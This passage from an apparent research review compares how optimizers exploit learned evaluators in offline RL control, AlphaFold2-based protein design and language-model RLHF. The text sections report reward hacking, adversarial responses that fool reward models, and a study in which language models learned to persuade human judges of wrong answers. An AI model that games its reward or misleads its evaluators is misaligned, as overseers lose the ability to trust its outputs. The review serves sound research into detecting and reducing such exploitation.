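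In the same experiments, Im and colleagues compared the gradients of DSRL's noise critic with those of the action critic it copies. The noise critic could match the action critic's values reasonably well and still have a gradient that pointed in a different direction, especially near sharp edges of the data manifold. They suggest that this is why DSRL never plugged in a light bulb on the real robot, although plain imitation sometimes did. Human ratings likewise constrain an image evaluator's scores but not its gradients.

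### Critic errors that remain on the data

Confining the policy greatly reduces the critic's error but doesn't remove it. Zhou and colleagues ran trained policies on Walker2d and compared the critic's value estimates with the discounted reward that followed. The confined policy's critic had a consistently low average error and no strong bias. Among the methods with an explicit penalty, BEAR's critic overestimated the value of actions and BRAC's underestimated it. BRAC performed better than BEAR, which fits the usual view that overestimation does more harm because the policy learns to choose overestimated actions.

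*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes critics that are wrong even on datasets with uniform coverage, where the policy has no unseen actions to exploit. It compared a critic whose training targets reach one step ahead with one whose targets reach 64 steps ahead. Both fitted their targets about equally well, but the one-step critic was much further from the true values. Small biases accumulate each time a critic learns from its own predictions, and longer steps mean fewer repetitions. An image evaluator scores one finished picture, so it doesn't have this problem.

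The other on-data error comes from choosing the action with the highest estimated value. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) calls it iterative error exploitation. The policy tends to choose actions that the critic happens to overrate, and the overestimate then spreads to earlier steps. The same mistakes persist because the algorithm reuses the same data every time.

As a simplified example, suppose every state has ten recorded actions that are equally good, and the critic's error on each is random with standard deviation $\sigma$. The critic overrates the action it scores highest by about $1.54\,\sigma$ on average. If it keeps learning from the value of that action, the formula for extrapolation error applies with $\delta=1.54\,\sigma$, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the overestimate grows to about $152\,\sigma$, even though all ten actions are in the data. If the algorithm instead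 estimates the value of the policy that collected the data and improves on it only once, the overestimate stays near $1.54\,\sigma$. This fits the paper's finding that one step of improvement often beats several.

The same selection effect leads image generators to overrated outputs, but without the factor of 99. Even if an evaluator's errors on ordinary pictures were random and small, a generator that searched many such pictures for the highest score would find overrated ones.

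According to *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty strength that keeps the policy closest to the data does not necessarily give the best performance. A very strong penalty lowers the critic's values for all actions, so the critic can no longer distinguish good ones from bad. *QPILOTS* (2026) relays the observation that training the policy to find good actions near the data can also limit performance more than the critic does. Im and colleagues' comparison methods support this, since they all trained their critics in the same way but varied in success.

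### Proteins designed through a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold2 predicts that shape from the sequence and estimates its own confidence. To design a protein, researchers can start from a random sequence and use the gradient of the confidence to change it until AlphaFold2 predicts the shape they want. They call this method hallucination.

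Hallucination optimizes the sequence itself, not the weights of a generator. No base model restricts the result, so the method resembles the search in which Salvatore and colleagues changed pixels to raise a CLIP score and got static. But the search space is much smaller. A sequence of 100 amino acids has about 2,000 adjustable numbers (a weight for each of the 20 kinds at each position), while a small picture has 150,528. The finished design must also have exactly one amino acid at each position, so no change can be as faint as an invisible pixel pattern.

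BindCraft, a method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, backpropagates through AlphaFold2. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* describes its workflow:

1. A version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins scores the designed protein together with its target, and gradient steps improve the predicted confidence and the contacts between them.
2. A sequence model such as SolubleMPNN, which proposes amino acids to fit a given shape, redesigns the positions that don't touch the target. This improves expression (whether cells produce the protein) and solubility.
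3. A version of AlphaFold2 that never trained on groups of proteins predicts the result again, and filters discard weak designs.

BindCraft's developers report that 10% to 100% of their laboratory-tested designs worked, depending on the target, according to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. Older methods based on physical energy calculations generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. These rates come from different targets and tests, but the difference is large. *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins* puts the best reported success rates at 10% or more for targets with a water-repelling site.

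So gradient ascent on an evaluator can produce outputs that are truly better. If AlphaFold2's gradient led mostly to sequences it wrongly scores highly, few of the designs would bind. But the success rates are for the whole workflow, in which designers replace much of the sequence found by gradient ascent and test only the designs that pass the filters. The rates therefore don't show how many of the original sequences would have worked.

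Sequence redesign offers some evidence about where the reward model's errors lie. *AlphaDesign* also searches for sequences that AlphaFold rates highly, using an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. It then replaces the best sequences with new ones from a model trained on natural protein structures, partly because designed proteins have often been hard to express and dissolve. *AlphaDesign* calls this step crucial for successful design with AlphaFold. According to the review *From Algorithms to Assets*, ProteinMPNN, from which SolubleMPNN derives, rescued designs that had failed in the laboratory.

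Redesign keeps the predicted shape and replaces the sequence with a more natural one, like replacing a generated picture with the nearest ordinary picture. If a failed design works after redesign, the shape was sound and the problem was in the sequence, as the off-manifold explanation predicts. A direct test would be to make the same designs with and without redesign and count how many of each work.

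Another explanation is that AlphaFold2's confidence doesn't measure expression or solubility. A sequence could fold exactly as predicted but still clump together. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* notes that when designs do express, their structures now often closely match the predictions. This suggests that the evaluator is usually right about shape and that many failures involve properties it wasn't designed to score. But the evidence covers only proteins that expressed, and no one knows what shape the others would have taken.

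Evaluators of this kind are also useful without gradients. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (Bennett, Coventry and colleagues, 2023) used AlphaFold2 or a similar network only to filter designs made by an older method, and the success rate rose nearly tenfold. The older method had not optimized the designs against the network, so the network's errors on them were less likely to be systematic.

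AlphaFold may also make errors close to natural proteins. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) changed five amino acids in natural sequences that were hundreds or thousands long, choosing substitutions that a standard similarity score rates as mild. Some predicted structures hardly changed, while others shifted by as much as 49.5 ångströms on average, about the size of a small protein. Most proteins would probably not change shape that much after five mild substitutions, so at least some of these predictions are likely wrong even though the sequences look natural. However, the study only compared predictions with each other and did not make any of the proteins.

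### Text: nonsense that scores well

Developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning on sampled responses. Because text is discrete, no reward gradient passes through the words to the model. Studies of this training therefore can't show where such a gradient would push a generator, but they show what a generator learns to produce when it optimizes a learned evaluator for a long time.

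*InfoRM* (2024) builds a reward model that first compresses each response into a short latent vector, keeping only what predicts human preference. Across many datasets, responses became outliers in this latent space when the language model over-optimized the reward. *InfoRM* turns their distance from the usual responses into an index that developers can watch during training.

A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), repeated the analysis with a standard reward model. In that model's latent space, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad responses. So whether a response looks "off the data" depends on the features used to measure distance, as it does for pictures.

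Some of the outlier result may also follow from the high scores. Suppose the score is a linear function of the latent vector, $r=w\cdot h$, and ordinary responses have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Then for any response

$$(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\ \ge\ \frac{(r-\bar r)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. A response that scores six standard deviations above average must therefore lie at least six standard deviations from the centre of the latent space, whether it is nonsense or excellent. Being an outlier in an evaluator's own features is weak evidence of an off-manifold exploit.

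*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that are low-quality and unlike a reward model's training data, but that the reward model scores highly. The method found such responses even for Nemotron 340B RM, a large and capable reward model. The researchers then added these responses to the reward model's training data. Language models trained with the new reward model hacked it less, and their training was more stable.

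The search looked only for responses outside the training data, so finding them doesn't show that ordinary training would find them too. The improvement after retraining is better evidence. If ordinary training had exploited only errors on ordinary text, examples of strange text should have helped little, unless the extra training made the reward model more accurate in general.

### Text: errors that the evaluators share

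Uehara and colleagues' conservative fine-tuning uses disagreement between several evaluators to find where the score is uncertain. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) tested ensembles of reward models for text in *Helping or Herding?*. When they trained a language model with one reward model, its responses did not improve according to another reward model trained on the same data. The ratings had left part of each reward model's behaviour undetermined, just as they leave a linear evaluator's behaviour undetermined off the data manifold.

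Combining the scores of several reward models reduced this over-optimization, and it worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their fine-tuning. This fits the idea that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share errors. But even separately pretrained ensembles didn't prevent all reward hacking, because their members had similar errors.

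An ensemble can reduce errors that vary between its members, but not errors that they all make. These shared errors are probably mostly on-manifold, such as a bias toward strong colour that image evaluators would all learn from the same raters. They could also arise off the manifold if similar networks extrapolate similarly.

### Text: answers that persuade people but are wrong

Some exploits fool even human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on an imperfect reward with training on an exact one, in question answering and programming. The exact reward comes from checking answers against the correct ones and running programs against tests. With the imperfect reward, the language models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong.

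Training on the exact reward instead raised correctness, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage better explanations, so people often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The study concludes that the imperfect reward led the models to exploit human weaknesses and that training on the exact reward had fewer side effects.

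A persuasive wrong answer is fluent, ordinary text, so it is an on-manifold exploit if the true value is correctness, but not if the true value is human approval. Image researchers define $r^*$ as human preference, so they can't detect the equivalent error. People who compare two pictures for a few seconds might choose the one with stronger colours and tire of it later. Even an evaluator that copied their choices perfectly would then lead a generator to make pictures they wouldn't want to keep.

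### Which exploits each field shows

| Field | What the optimizer changes | Check on the true value | Exploits that the evidence mostly shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control with unrestricted actions | The policy's weights, by the critic's gradient | Return in a simulator | Actions outside the critic's training data |
| Control with actions kept near the data | The choice of noise or code, often by the critic's gradient | Return in a simulator or on a robot | Smaller overestimates on the data, and strange noise if nothing limits it |
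| Protein design | The sequence, by the predictor's gradient or by evolution | Laboratory tests of expression and binding | Unnatural sequences with a sound predicted shape, or qualities that the predictor doesn't score |
| Language models | The model's weights, by sampling | Correct answers, program tests or human judges | Both strange text and ordinary text that persuades |

Control provides the best evidence that a policy can exploit errors outside the evaluator's training data, because experimenters can measure both the critic's estimate and the real return. It is also the field least comparable to image generation in codimension, since a robot has a handful of motors and an image has hundreds of thousands of colour values. Although a dataset can cover most of the possible actions in so few dimensions, the policy still found actions that the critic overrated.

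Protein design has the most encouraging results, even though it uses an unrestricted search, which should be the most likely to exploit a model's errors. AlphaFold2 may do better because it learned from measured structures of real proteins, a more accurate target than the quick human choices between generated images that PickScore and HPSv2 learned from. But the protein workflow also includes a step that makes the sequence more natural, which reward-gradient training of image generators usually lacks.
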